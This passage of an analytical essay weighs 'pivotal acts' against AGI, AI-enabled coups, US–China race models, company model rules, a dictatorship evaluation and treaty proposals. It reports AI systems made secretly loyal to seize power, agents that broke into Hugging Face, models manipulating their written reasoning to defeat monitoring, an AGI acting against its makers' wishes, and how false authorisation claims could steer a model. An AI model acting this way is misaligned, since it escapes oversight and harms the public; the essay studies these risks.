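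The trust dilemma supports part of this view. A country that holds back alone gets the worst payoff in every table above, so a government convinced China will race has a reason to race too. Aschenbrenner also expected a lead to make AI safer. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could give up some of it to do more work on alignment. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. His plan resembles the argument for a pivotal act, with a country in place of the careful company that finishes first.

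It is hard to keep a lead that is large enough to leave time for safety but small enough not to frighten a rival into attacking. Katzke and Futerman argue that China might tolerate an American project if China thought it could still win, but the race would then have to be so close that it left no time for safety. A comfortable American lead would give China a stronger reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not strike first, and that it would later either accept America's terms or lose its government without unacceptable harm.

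Publicly arguing for a lead can itself alarm rivals. Amodei hoped that military superiority would produce an "eternal 1991". Many Americans remember 1991 as the year democracy won the Cold War, but the leaders in Moscow lost their state that year. Advocates of a lead could reasonably reply that China would worry about American superintelligence regardless of what anyone wrote, and that if the United States trusted China and was wrong, it might never recover. They would still need to explain how the United States could stay far ahead without provoking an attack.

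RAND's 2026 "Freedom of Action" strategy aims to "build and preserve the ability to secure U.S. geopolitical advantage" and to ensure that humanity survives with some control over its future, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (*Import AI 473*, 2026). It recommends spending money now on AI safety, on monitoring AI at home and abroad, and on technology for verifying agreements, because nobody yet knows which approach will turn out best. It does not commit the United States to racing, and American dominance is only one of seven strategies the report considers. According to the report, "a unilateral strategy may be sensible" if a decisive advantage is possible and the United States can keep it.

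In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster however AI develops, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. Both proposals are more cautious than Aschenbrenner's, but a rival that sees the United States preserving the ability to dominate cannot easily tell whether it has decided to use that ability.

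### What the United States and China have told each other

The two governments discussed these dangers in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

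US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, could not point to any written statement of this agreement from the talks.

These accounts suggest that each government believes the other takes the loss of human control seriously, or at least finds it useful to say so. They are less reassuring about domination, because neither includes a promise not to seek a decisive lead, and the commitment problem would make such a promise hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues note that Trump also declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" that autumn, and Chinese officials were presumably aware of the statement.

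The talks are consistent with a trust dilemma, in which both sides want reassurance before they hold back, but also with a prisoner's dilemma, since a government that intends to race loses nothing by talking. The incident channel may be the most useful result, because a government that sees something alarming can ask about it before attacking. But the talks also weaken one reason to think governments would not attack, because leaders who hold summits about superintelligence are unlikely to keep dismissing it as science fiction.

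### When the bid comes from a company

Under MAIM, several governments can each stop a dangerous project, and each knows that the others can stop its own. A company that destroyed the world's GPUs would act alone and affect every country at once, including its own.

The company would have a commitment problem with all of these governments. It could promise to use its AGI only to destroy GPUs, but governments would have to consider everything else the system could do. An AGI that could find and destroy every GPU on Earth might also be able to disable nuclear forces. The company would also have no record of keeping treaties, which might otherwise reassure them.

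The company's own government could respond most easily. It could close the company with a court order enforced by police, or it could take over the project. If it took over, a private plan to save humanity would become a national bid for dominance, and other countries would have all the reasons described above to sabotage it. Foreign governments might suspect a takeover even if none had happened. Intervening would be harder for them than for the company's own government, because attacking a laboratory in California means attacking the United States.

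A pivotal act might frighten governments less than a rival's victory if it treated every country alike. In the example at the start of this section, A expects to keep only 5 once B has a superintelligence. If a company prevented both countries from building one and then gave up its power, A could keep its 50. A government that expected to lose the race might quietly welcome this. But it would have to trust a company with foreign owners and staff not to favor its home country, and to give up its power afterwards.

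The company could try to avoid this by keeping its plan secret until it was ready to act. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for national projects that applies here too. If foreign spies can infiltrate the company, they can steal its work and help their own country catch up, so the company may not have enough of a lead to act. If they can't, their governments may see no option but to use force.

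A pivotal act may be unnecessary if governments can sabotage AI projects. Yudkowsky argued that developers need an AGI to stop their rivals because, without one, they are only about as capable as those rivals. But governments have spies and armed forces, and Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could already disrupt the largest AI projects. Clark describes a strategy on RAND's list in which the United States halts its own frontier development and stops foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary. This would be as invasive as many pivotal acts, and attacking another nuclear power's programme could start a war. But the United States would not need to build an AGI first, and stopping its own projects would give other countries less reason to think it was seeking dominance.

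## Would a successful pivotal act leave one group ruling by force?

If a company melted the world's GPUs and wanted a lasting ban on AI development, it might have to start governing, because it would have only its AGI and its staff to enforce the ban. A government that destroyed other countries' AI programmes would already have an army, courts and inspectors for this.

### After the chips melt

In the discussion of Critch's first essay, one critic said they had never understood what a team would do after a successful pivotal act. The critic expected every government on Earth to treat the team as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. Countries would then rebuild their GPU factories and carry on as before, but more hostile to each other and more eager to race. To stop them, the team would need an AI that could defeat every country's armed forces. To keep society from collapsing,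 it would also have to become the government, take over the existing ones or persuade them to go along. The critic concluded that any act that counted as pivotal would turn the team into "an AGI-powered world government".

An attack on the team is less certain than the critic suggests, since no government could attack a team it could not identify. Rebuilding is more likely, because Yudkowsky's imagined machines would affect only GPUs, leaving the factories standing and the engineers still able to make chips. A lasting ban would require somebody to find out who was making advanced chips, decide which chips the ban covered, and stop anyone who refused to comply, including states with armies.

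A defender of pivotal acts thought the team carrying one out might not need military power. It could win governments over with AGI-written propaganda, or release tiny machines that kept destroying GPUs, were extremely hard to eradicate and did little else. The defender offered these only as examples of the range of possibilities. The critic replied that a team with that much power over public opinion would already be a world government, and that engineers would design chips the machines did not recognise as GPUs. Somebody would then have to keep updating the machines' definition of a GPU. The critic argued that this person would in effect be regulating the whole world, with no court to hear appeals.

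This is a problem for the hope that a pivotal act needs only a narrow AI. The AI in Arbital's upload example is not allowed to model human minds in much detail. But an AI that had to hold off the world's armies would need to predict what generals will do, and one that helped its makers govern would need to notice when a factory owner was lying. Both tasks require much of the knowledge about people that the restriction is meant to exclude. The critic thought that making such a general AI safe would be "not much easier" than building a fully friendly one. If so, a team able to carry out the plan safely would have nearly solved the problem the plan was supposed to postpone.

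The team might enforce only the rule about chips and leave existing governments to run schools, taxes and police. Its human staff could negotiate, while the AI supplied weapons that nobody could resist. This would require a less versatile AI than ruling everything would. But a group that can defeat every army to enforce one rule can enforce others the same way, and the rest of the world would have only its promise not to.

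### Acts that need less force

Uploading researchers looks like the best way to avoid all this, because it doesn't require anyone to guard the world's chip factories while the uploads think. The critic conceded that it might work, but noted that an AI good enough at neuroscience would have to be fairly general. Another participant suggested using a limited AGI to build a separate scanning system, which would learn on simple living tissue and then on increasingly complex animals. Only this system, not the AGI, would ever scan a human. They feared that it would come too late, once the necessary hardware existed. Someone else recalled a person from MIRI arguing that the upload plan was unworkable too, but was not sure of the reasons.

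Even if the pivotal act worked, the uploads could gain a great deal of power without using force. They could spend some of their extra thinking time on weapons, political strategy or breaking into computers, and nobody outside could keep up with them.

Another commenter proposed that AI developers sign a contract in advance, agreeing to abandon their projects if the first AGI or its creators asked them to. In return, the creators would treat them well. The winner would then need force only against those who had refused to sign. This would be an improvement, since most of the people affected would have agreed to the halt. But the holdouts might include a nuclear power, and the signatories would be relying on whoever won to keep the promise of good treatment.

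### Can a group promise to hand power back?

Temporary control would be less alarming than permanent rule, but the group might not give it up. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for emergencies, usually for no more than six months, and for about three centuries they gave up the office. The senators, magistrates and citizen soldiers around them expected them to leave. The arrangement broke down in the first century BC, when Sulla and then Caesar took the office with armies loyal to them personally.

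Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that a group with an AGI might not depend on anyone outside it. Today even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to obey. A ruler with sufficiently advanced AI could replace all of them, as well as close allies, so strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their effect. The ruler could also have AI systems pursue the same goals far into the future, which could let the regime outlast its founder.

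The group would also have a principled reason to keep power. It might believe that the risk of somebody building an unaligned AGI is 1% a year under its own control and would be 3% a year if governments took over. It could then sincerely intend to give up power and still decide every year to wait. The argument that justified the pivotal act would also justify keeping power for as long as the danger lasted. A promise to give up power is easier to believe when the job has a clear end, such as a tested solution to alignment that everyone has adopted, but the group would probably decide for itself whether that had happened.

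The group could try to limit its own power, for example by training its AGI to stop obeying it after a fixed date and letting outsiders check that nobody had altered the system after training. Forethought recommends a similar check, in which developers take a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and store copies in several safe places. This would not reveal a loyalty that the developers had built in before they took the fingerprint, or an undisclosed second AGI. Outside auditors might also miss a hidden loyalty because the group's technology would be far ahead of theirs.

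A promise to hand back power would be most credible if other people held some of the controls from the start, so that the group could not keep power without them. But those people could also stop the act. The group would have to share its decision with them, and would lose the ability to act quickly and alone that was supposed to be the advantage of a pivotal act.

Some defenders accept that a pivotal act would be unpleasant but say it may be necessary. They can agree with everything critics say about the aftermath and still prefer coercion to extinction. This answers the objection only if the act works. If a group destroyed the world's chips and then lost control of the situation, it would have used force on everyone without making them any safer.

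### What would also stop a coup

Forethought identifies three ways in which advanced AI could make coups easier. Leaders could staff an army or a government with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build AI systems that pass every test but are secretly loyal to a person or group and later act for them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. These risks reinforce each other. For example, a chief executive whose engineers are all obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal, with no human employees there to object.

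The study considers AI that surpasses the best human experts. It estimates that if such systems ran as efficiently as the human brain, an AI company could afford millions or billions of copies by 2030. The group might not need to defeat a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

One of the study's fictional scenarios comes close to a pivotal act. The American government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project. As the project nears superintelligence, he fears the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to him. When the President later tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state. He may well believe he is preventing a catastrophe, but the people he governs have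 no way to remove him if he is wrong.

The proposed safeguards do not depend on the plotters' motives, so many of them would also obstruct a well-meant group that planned to destroy its rivals' chips:

| Safeguard | Effect on a secret plan to destroy rivals' chips |
|---|---|
| AI systems follow the law | The AI refuses to hack or wreck other people's property |
| Governments oversee weapons research | Officials learn about the chip-destroying machines while the group is designing them |
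| Several people must approve access to unrestricted models | One executive cannot start the project alone |
| The AI alerts independent bodies to requests for help with a coup | An alert reaches outsiders, if the AI recognises the plan as a coup |
| Several organisations share the strongest capabilities | Rivals and governments can build defences |

Uploading volunteers would avoid most of these measures, because it wouldn't have to break any law. Sharing capabilities would still affect it, because other groups could then create their own fast-thinking researchers. A strike that a legislature openly authorised might also be lawful in the country that carried it out, though not in the countries it hit.

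Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but expects that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only if they get an easy chance. A well-meaning person who never planned a pivotal act but would carry one out given the chance is also an opportunist in this sense. Rules that prevent such opportunities would stop this person more reliably than they would stop a group that had prepared for years.

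As a safeguard, the paper favours several AI projects of similar ability over one that is far ahead, because the projects can then check each other's systems. But Yudkowsky fears a world in which several developers can each build something that kills everyone. The paper acknowledges this tension, and says that a single project could reduce racing and allow more spending on safety. It still advises against centralising development unless other risks make it necessary. For dangerous abilities such as weapons design, it suggests that several trusted bodies, but not the public, have oversight or access.

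### What companies tell their models

AI developers have adopted some rules of this kind. Anthropic trains its models to follow Claude's constitution. The version published in January 2026 forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether people gain power through a process widely seen as fair, whether others can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. If Claude becomes convinced that helping someone gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI commits to not letting them be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

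A secret plan to melt the world's GPUs would fail all three of Anthropic's tests of legitimacy. Its makers would presumably say that the world would end otherwise, but the constitution tells Claude to distrust that sort of argument. A company that trained its AGI this way and later decided on an invasive pivotal act might find that the AGI refused to help. The company would then have to retrain the system or use a version without the restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on tests before the model's release, mentions one such version, a "helpful-only" model with no safeguards.

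Rules like these also give power to whoever writes them. Early in 2026 Anthropic fell out with the American government after Amodei refused to allow certain uses of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the US military, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he would go to jail before following an unconstitutional order. A model that refuses a president's illegal order protects the public, but a company that decides which orders are illegal has some of the power the rules were meant to keep from it.

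### Do the models refuse?

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andy Hall tested whether models keep to such rules. Hall wrote 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians, such as setting up mass surveillance, spreading disinformation and using customer data to find a company's critics. The requests had six levels of difficulty. Some were blunt, some used euphemisms, and others were spread over a conversation or placed inside a document. At the hardest level, Hall asked for a routine change to software plainly built for an authoritarian purpose.

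In March 2026 Hall tested five models on every scenario, without the standing instructions that companies normally add. AI models took turns grading the answers out of 5, and none graded its own. A score of 4 or more counted as resistance.

| Model | Blunt requests resisted | All requests resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | All | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most | 59% |
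| Grok 4 | Half | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Just over 20% | 8% |

When the request was about code, all five models complied nearly every time, so the gap between them almost disappeared. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. Claude added logging to software that gave worse answers to people who criticised the company. In one of the very rare refusals, Claude would not improve a program for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities.

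The failures with code matter most for a pivotal act. A team that wanted to destroy its rivals' hardware would have thousands of engineering tasks to hand out, and most of them would look harmless. It would also have a better excuse than the dictators in Hall's scenarios. But a project of that size would give an AI many chances to notice the plan, and raising the alarm once could be enough if the warning reached somebody outside the team. If the AI refused a task and only the team's leaders saw the refusal, they could reword the request and try again.

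Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had begun using the test to train and evaluate its models, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy". Claude Opus 4.8 did better than earlier models, and the more capable Mythos seemed to do better still. But training on a test makes it a weaker measure, so Hall wants new scenarios that developers have not seen. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a secondary account of a later round with 20 models, reports scores of 91% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its figures are not fully consistent with each other, so they are only a rough guide.

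Progress on related measures has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the new model goes along with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. It is also somewhat more likely to believe people who claim authorisation they can't prove. A team planning a pivotal act could exploit this by telling its AI that a government had secretly approved the plan.

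None of these tests covers the people with the most access. Hall points out that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official can always get around a model's guardrails. Hall therefore wants rules that bind those people from outside the model, much as a constitution binds a government. Refusal training may still stop an ordinary employee, or slow an executive who has to ask colleagues for an unrestricted version, but it offers little protection against leaders who control the training and agree with each other.

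### Humans in charge, but which ones?

The rulers after a pivotal act might not be human. A commenter on Critch's essay thought that an aligned AGI might prevent the end of the world whatever its makers wanted, because almost any long-term task would go badly if the world ended. The makers would then have set off the act without choosing to, and the AGI would control what came next. Even if the makers gave the orders, a company of a few thousand people could not police every chip factory on Earth alone. It would have to let AI systems decide which sites looked suspicious and, when time was short, which to disable.

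Researchers disagree about how much control people should give up. The researcher known online as davidad predicted that superintelligent AI would turn out well for humans only if they lost control of it. Critch replied that humanity should try to delegate control intelligently rather than lose it, often in ways that no individual could micromanage, as it already does with public water supplies and the electrical grid. Davidad agreed, and preferred to speak of giving up a lot of control gradually and intentionally.

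Enforcing a ban on AGI would involve technical tasks such as finding hidden data centres, but deciding that their owners may not run them is an act of government. Requiring that humans stay in charge would not settle who should make that decision, since a company that ruled the world through a perfectly obedient AGI would meet that requirement. Democratic control is a stricter condition, which would rule out government by the company as well as by its AI, unless the people they governed could vote to end the arrangement and enforce the result.

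## Could many institutions reach the same result together?

Critch agrees that humanity must change course to survive AGI, but he wants many institutions to share the work. In his first essay, Idea A (for "Alright") is that humanity should have emergency devices for disabling computers, and Idea B (for "Bad") is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build them.

Critch accepts Idea A because disabling hardware would do far less incidental damage than explosives or mass manipulation. He expects Idea B to cause fear and racing. He also thinks it is dangerous to let an AGI carry out, or even recommend, an attack on other people's property, since the AGI might be deceiving its makers.

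Yudkowsky replied that Idea A sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, which he thought should be vastly simpler. Critch conceded that he might bet the same way if he were observing from outside the universe, but he didn't think giving up on mainstream institutions was productive. Their disagreement may therefore be mainly about whether to keep working with those institutions when success is unlikely.

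A company could also slide from Idea A into Idea B. One commenter pointed out that a company with an AGI would have to persuade governments to act, and could do so by anything from ordinary lobbying to having its AGI secretly control them. In that last case, the governments would only be carrying out the company's own pivotal act. Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with unlimited technical ability needs nobody's permission, and a ruler with unlimited political power needs no advanced AI, but any realistic plan needs some of both. An organisation that rules out force therefore has to be much better at politics.

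### An immune system for the internet

Critch's second essay gives an example of what many institutions might build. In it, the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters is ready to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Critch calls this an "AI immune system". He asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that it would be enough to make humanity safe, but he doesn't claim that it would be.

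The finished system is the pivotal outcome. Reaching it would be a pivotal act if one company imposed the system on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each did part of the work, such as designing the emitters or installing them in one country. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues that the process is safer because the world changes a piece at a time. He also thinks it is easier, because it would avoid the alarm and hiring problems he expects from a plan to act alone, though he does not predict that the attempt will succeed.

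Yudkowsky thought the example sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AGIs had rewritten every system to be unhackable. He also wanted to know who would run the "world global dictatorship" in charge of the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He asked whether AI drones would kill the leaders who resisted, and who would control the drones.

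Critch's example covers who builds the parts but not who decides to fire. Each country could control the emitters on its own territory, which would avoid a world dictatorship. But a government that did not believe an AI was dangerous could then leave it running. To stop that AI, somebody would need the power to overrule the government, which would make the system more like a pivotal act.

Two other commenters considered whether anyone could build such a system securely. One, an engineer, argued that a computer can be practically impossible to hack if it runs fixed code, accepts no outside programs and has very few inputs. A monitor for rogue AI can't be that simple, because it has to read internet traffic that the AI may have written. The engineer proposed spreading this job over many machines, each of which could send only a short alert in a fixed format to a central supervisor. The machines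 would also send regular signals, so the supervisor would notice if an attacker crashed one of them. People would review every alert before anything fired.

This design protects the supervisor, but it doesn't specify what the machines should look for. Neither commenter could say what a rogue AI looks like from outside, or how to distinguish one from a criminal hacker or an intelligence agency. That left them with only bad options. An imprecise detector will shut down everybody's computers if its threshold is low and miss the AI if its threshold is high. A precise detector that nobody updates has to work on every future AI. If people update it, a rogue AI can attack the developers who write the updates.

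The engineer also suspected that a non-nuclear pulse weapon still needs a chemical warhead, so a network of emitters might be a network of missiles. If a system in the United States found a rogue AI in China, it would have to fire a missile at China.

Detection has remained difficult since 2022. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they act. He reports that this method is becoming less reliable, because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. A monitor with access only to network traffic would have even less evidence.

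### Do small steps add up?

Besides fearing delays to careful projects, Bensinger worried that people who insist on a process will design Rube Goldberg machines, or absurdly elaborate plans. With so many steps and actors, it becomes hard to find the part of the plan that is supposed to save the world and check whether it works. Each step can also fail. A plan that needs ten independent steps to succeed, each with a 90% chance, has only about a 35% chance of working.

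A critic answered that thinking in terms of pivotal acts excludes useful proposals from the start, such as a programme that would persuade 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. No single year of the programme would upset the gameboard, so the critic argued that Yudkowsky's definition encourages people to ignore it. The critic wanted people to ask which small changes would together move the industry to a different equilibrium.

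Suppose there are ten careless developers, and each year a fifth of those remaining reform. About three are still careless after five years, and one after ten. If the danger is proportional to the number of careless developers, the programme removes most of it. If a single careless developer can kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes, the programme only delays disaster. The small steps could still succeed if each made the next one easier. For example, the seven developers that had reformed by year five might lobby for a law that bound the other three.

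A different commenter complained that advocates of gradual measures rarely state how much time each measure would add or how the measures would combine. These advocates usually offer a few more months or years, yet imply that enough such measures would make humanity safe without a pivotal act. The complaint is reasonable, though supporters of pivotal acts have not given numbers for their own proposals either.

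Bensinger estimated that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2–5% chance that it will be a pivotal process. His critic gave a similar figure for acts planned as pivotal. Neither showed a calculation. Bensinger suggested that both sides publicly treat both kinds of plan as worth evaluating, because even a 10% chance that humanity needs a pivotal act would be a good reason not to make the subject taboo.

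Another participant thought the argument could progress only if people discussed specific outcomes. Supporters of pivotal acts could at least describe a world in which nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI and explain why it would be safe. The participant knew of no equally concrete proposal for a process, and doubted that the immune system was either achievable or pivotal.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

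Wentworth thought gain-of-function research showed how little to expect from governments. People knew what plagues look like, scientists had already demonstrated frightening capabilities, and people had plenty of ideas for regulating the research, yet the world had not banned it. He considered AI a harder case because its worst problems are difficult to notice and companies have an enormous financial incentive to keep developing it. He asked how a company's demonstration of dangerous AI would lead the world's governments to work together to prevent such AI.

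One reply was that governments might react more strongly to a threat to themselves. An engineered virus endangers individual people much more than it endangers a state, whereas an AI that could overthrow a government threatens the people who would have to approve a ban. Others discussed campaigning against gain-of-function research as practice for AI. One of them vaguely recalled that leading biosecurity experts had not concentrated on a ban because they saw easier ways to make progress. If so, the lack of a ban is weaker evidence of what governments will refuse, since some of the people best placed to ask for one had other priorities.

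About a year later, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his comment, though not necessarily much. He thought the world had moved "marginally closer" to governments stopping work on AI capabilities, but there was still no ban and he did not expect one.

The United States has since restricted gain-of-function research. It had previously paused federal funding, from 2014 to 2017, for work that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and suspended federally funded work of this kind at home, at least until officials had written a new policy. The order did not ban research without federal funding, and it could not bind other governments.

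Critch can cite this as a case of a government eventually acting on a danger that experts had argued about for years. But it is far from the worldwide ban Wentworth had in mind, and it came five years after the start of a pandemic that some people blame on such research. It also depended on public money, since governments fund much of the research on dangerous pathogens and can stop a lot of it by withholding grants. Leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government would have to forbid their work by law, against the wishes of a very rich industry.

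### When would a country choose a moratorium?

A common objection to any international halt is that countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes this with a model of two countries trying to build a superintelligence. Each country either races or pauses. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins, its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers.

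A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Both countries lose C in a catastrophe. In the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, a rival's victory could be as bad as a disaster, but a disaster could never be worse. In this model, C can be any size, so a government may consider extinction much worse than defeat.

If both countries make the same choice, a country with a lead of Δ wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ is larger when the race is less predictable. The advantage of racing against a rival that pauses depends on B = 0.15/σ. The country does best to pause in two situations:

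- If its rival pauses, when C is at least (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1
- If its rival races, when C is at least (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1

These formulas give the following minimum values of C:

| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal, smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
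| Equal, less predictable race (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Ahead by 0.2 (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | Any | 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2 (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the top row, two equal countries race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If they think it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, they face a trust dilemma.

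In an unequal race with C at 2.5, by contrast, the leading country pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the trailing country races because it has no other good chance of catching up. A moratorium then requires the trailing country to fear a catastrophe more than the leader does. If C is above 3.6, both pause, and the leader does not have to trust its rival.

The model gives another way to estimate the harm of planning to shut down every rival. If the plan raises W from 0.7 to 1, it doubles the level of fear at which two equal countries can agree to pause, from 0.8 to 1.6.

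Anybody who takes human extinction seriously would probably set C well above 1.6, so the model suggests that governments race because they doubt the danger or distrust each other. But its assumptions favor a moratorium. A country that "pauses" in the model still builds a superintelligence, only more slowly and with no risk, so if both countries pause, one of them is certain to end up with a safe system. A real moratorium would give researchers more time but wouldn't guarantee that they solved alignment. The race in the model also ends as soon as one country wins, so nobody has to stop the loser from building an unsafe system later. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, and they note that politicians facing an election may not act in their country's long-term interest.

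They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and later called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The evidence shows growing concern, but a government can sign a declaration without believing that a catastrophe would be worse than losing to China.

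US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the opposite ranking in September 2026. He said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In the model, this describes a country with W close to 1 that is certain its rival will race. Such a country pauses only if C is very high, so evidence that China would also hold back might change American policy more than another warning about extinction.

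### OpenAI's calls for a slowdown

Bessent spoke two days after Pachocki published his essay. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development in response. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards. He wanted those standards to become widely mandated "safety bars" that developers must clear before continuing, and that auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce.

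Other proposals followed within weeks. Altman told employees that OpenAI might slow down and seek coordination with other laboratories, according to *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (Free Press Journal, 2026). He also suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). On 21 September OpenAI called on the United States to lead an international effort to write technical standards for frontier AI, including self-improving systems (*OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

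A voluntary slowdown does not bind companies that decline to join, and an agreement among those that do could violate antitrust law. Governments might therefore have to act before the companies could legally restrain each other. Technical standards would help inspectors measure whether a system was safe, but somebody would still have to punish developers who ignored them. Mandatory safety bars would come much closer to a pivotal outcome. If every developer in the world had to meet them, and they correctly separated safe systems from unsafe ones, nobody could build an unaligned AGI. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how its models will generalise from their training to new situations, so it is unclear what such a bar would test.

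Meanwhile, OpenAI is still building the technology that it wants the world to develop more slowly. Pachocki writes that the company focuses its research on self-improving AI because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, noted that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing publicly and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI's position could also be sincere, because a company in a trust dilemma will ask for a joint slowdown and keep racing until it gets one.

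In July, 1,386 AI company employees had made a more modest request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. It didn't ask anybody to slow down yet, so it would not enforce anything. It still resembles Idea A, because the signatories want the world to be able to slow this research before it needs to, and they want governments to lead the work.

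### Treaties and the Manchester Compact

Several groups have now written the kind of concrete plan that Yudkowsky and others asked for in 2022. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the plan is to slow research, require more transparency from laboratories, and spread power across more companies and countries. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise the group's scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, verify compliance, and then spend a cautious decade solving alignment. AI still changes society very quickly in the scenario, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

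If the ban held and researchers solved alignment, two governments and many companies would have produced a pivotal outcome together. Spreading power makes domination by one company less likely, but it is harder to combine with a ban because it gives inspectors more developers to watch.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances in AI until developers can proceed without catastrophic risk, while people keep access to today's safe applications. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track advanced chips and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. Of the plans discussed here, this comes closest to the outcome that melting the GPUs was supposed to produce, except that governments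 would control the chips instead of destroying them and wouldn't need an AGI to do it.

No major power has agreed to such a treaty. According to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. This is a reasonable expectation because nuclear warheads have no commercial use, while companies all over the world buy AI chips for ordinary business, and a stolen model is much easier to copy than a missile. Supporters of a ban see the recent hacking incidents as a reason to hurry anyway. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

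The British government has proposed a milder agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

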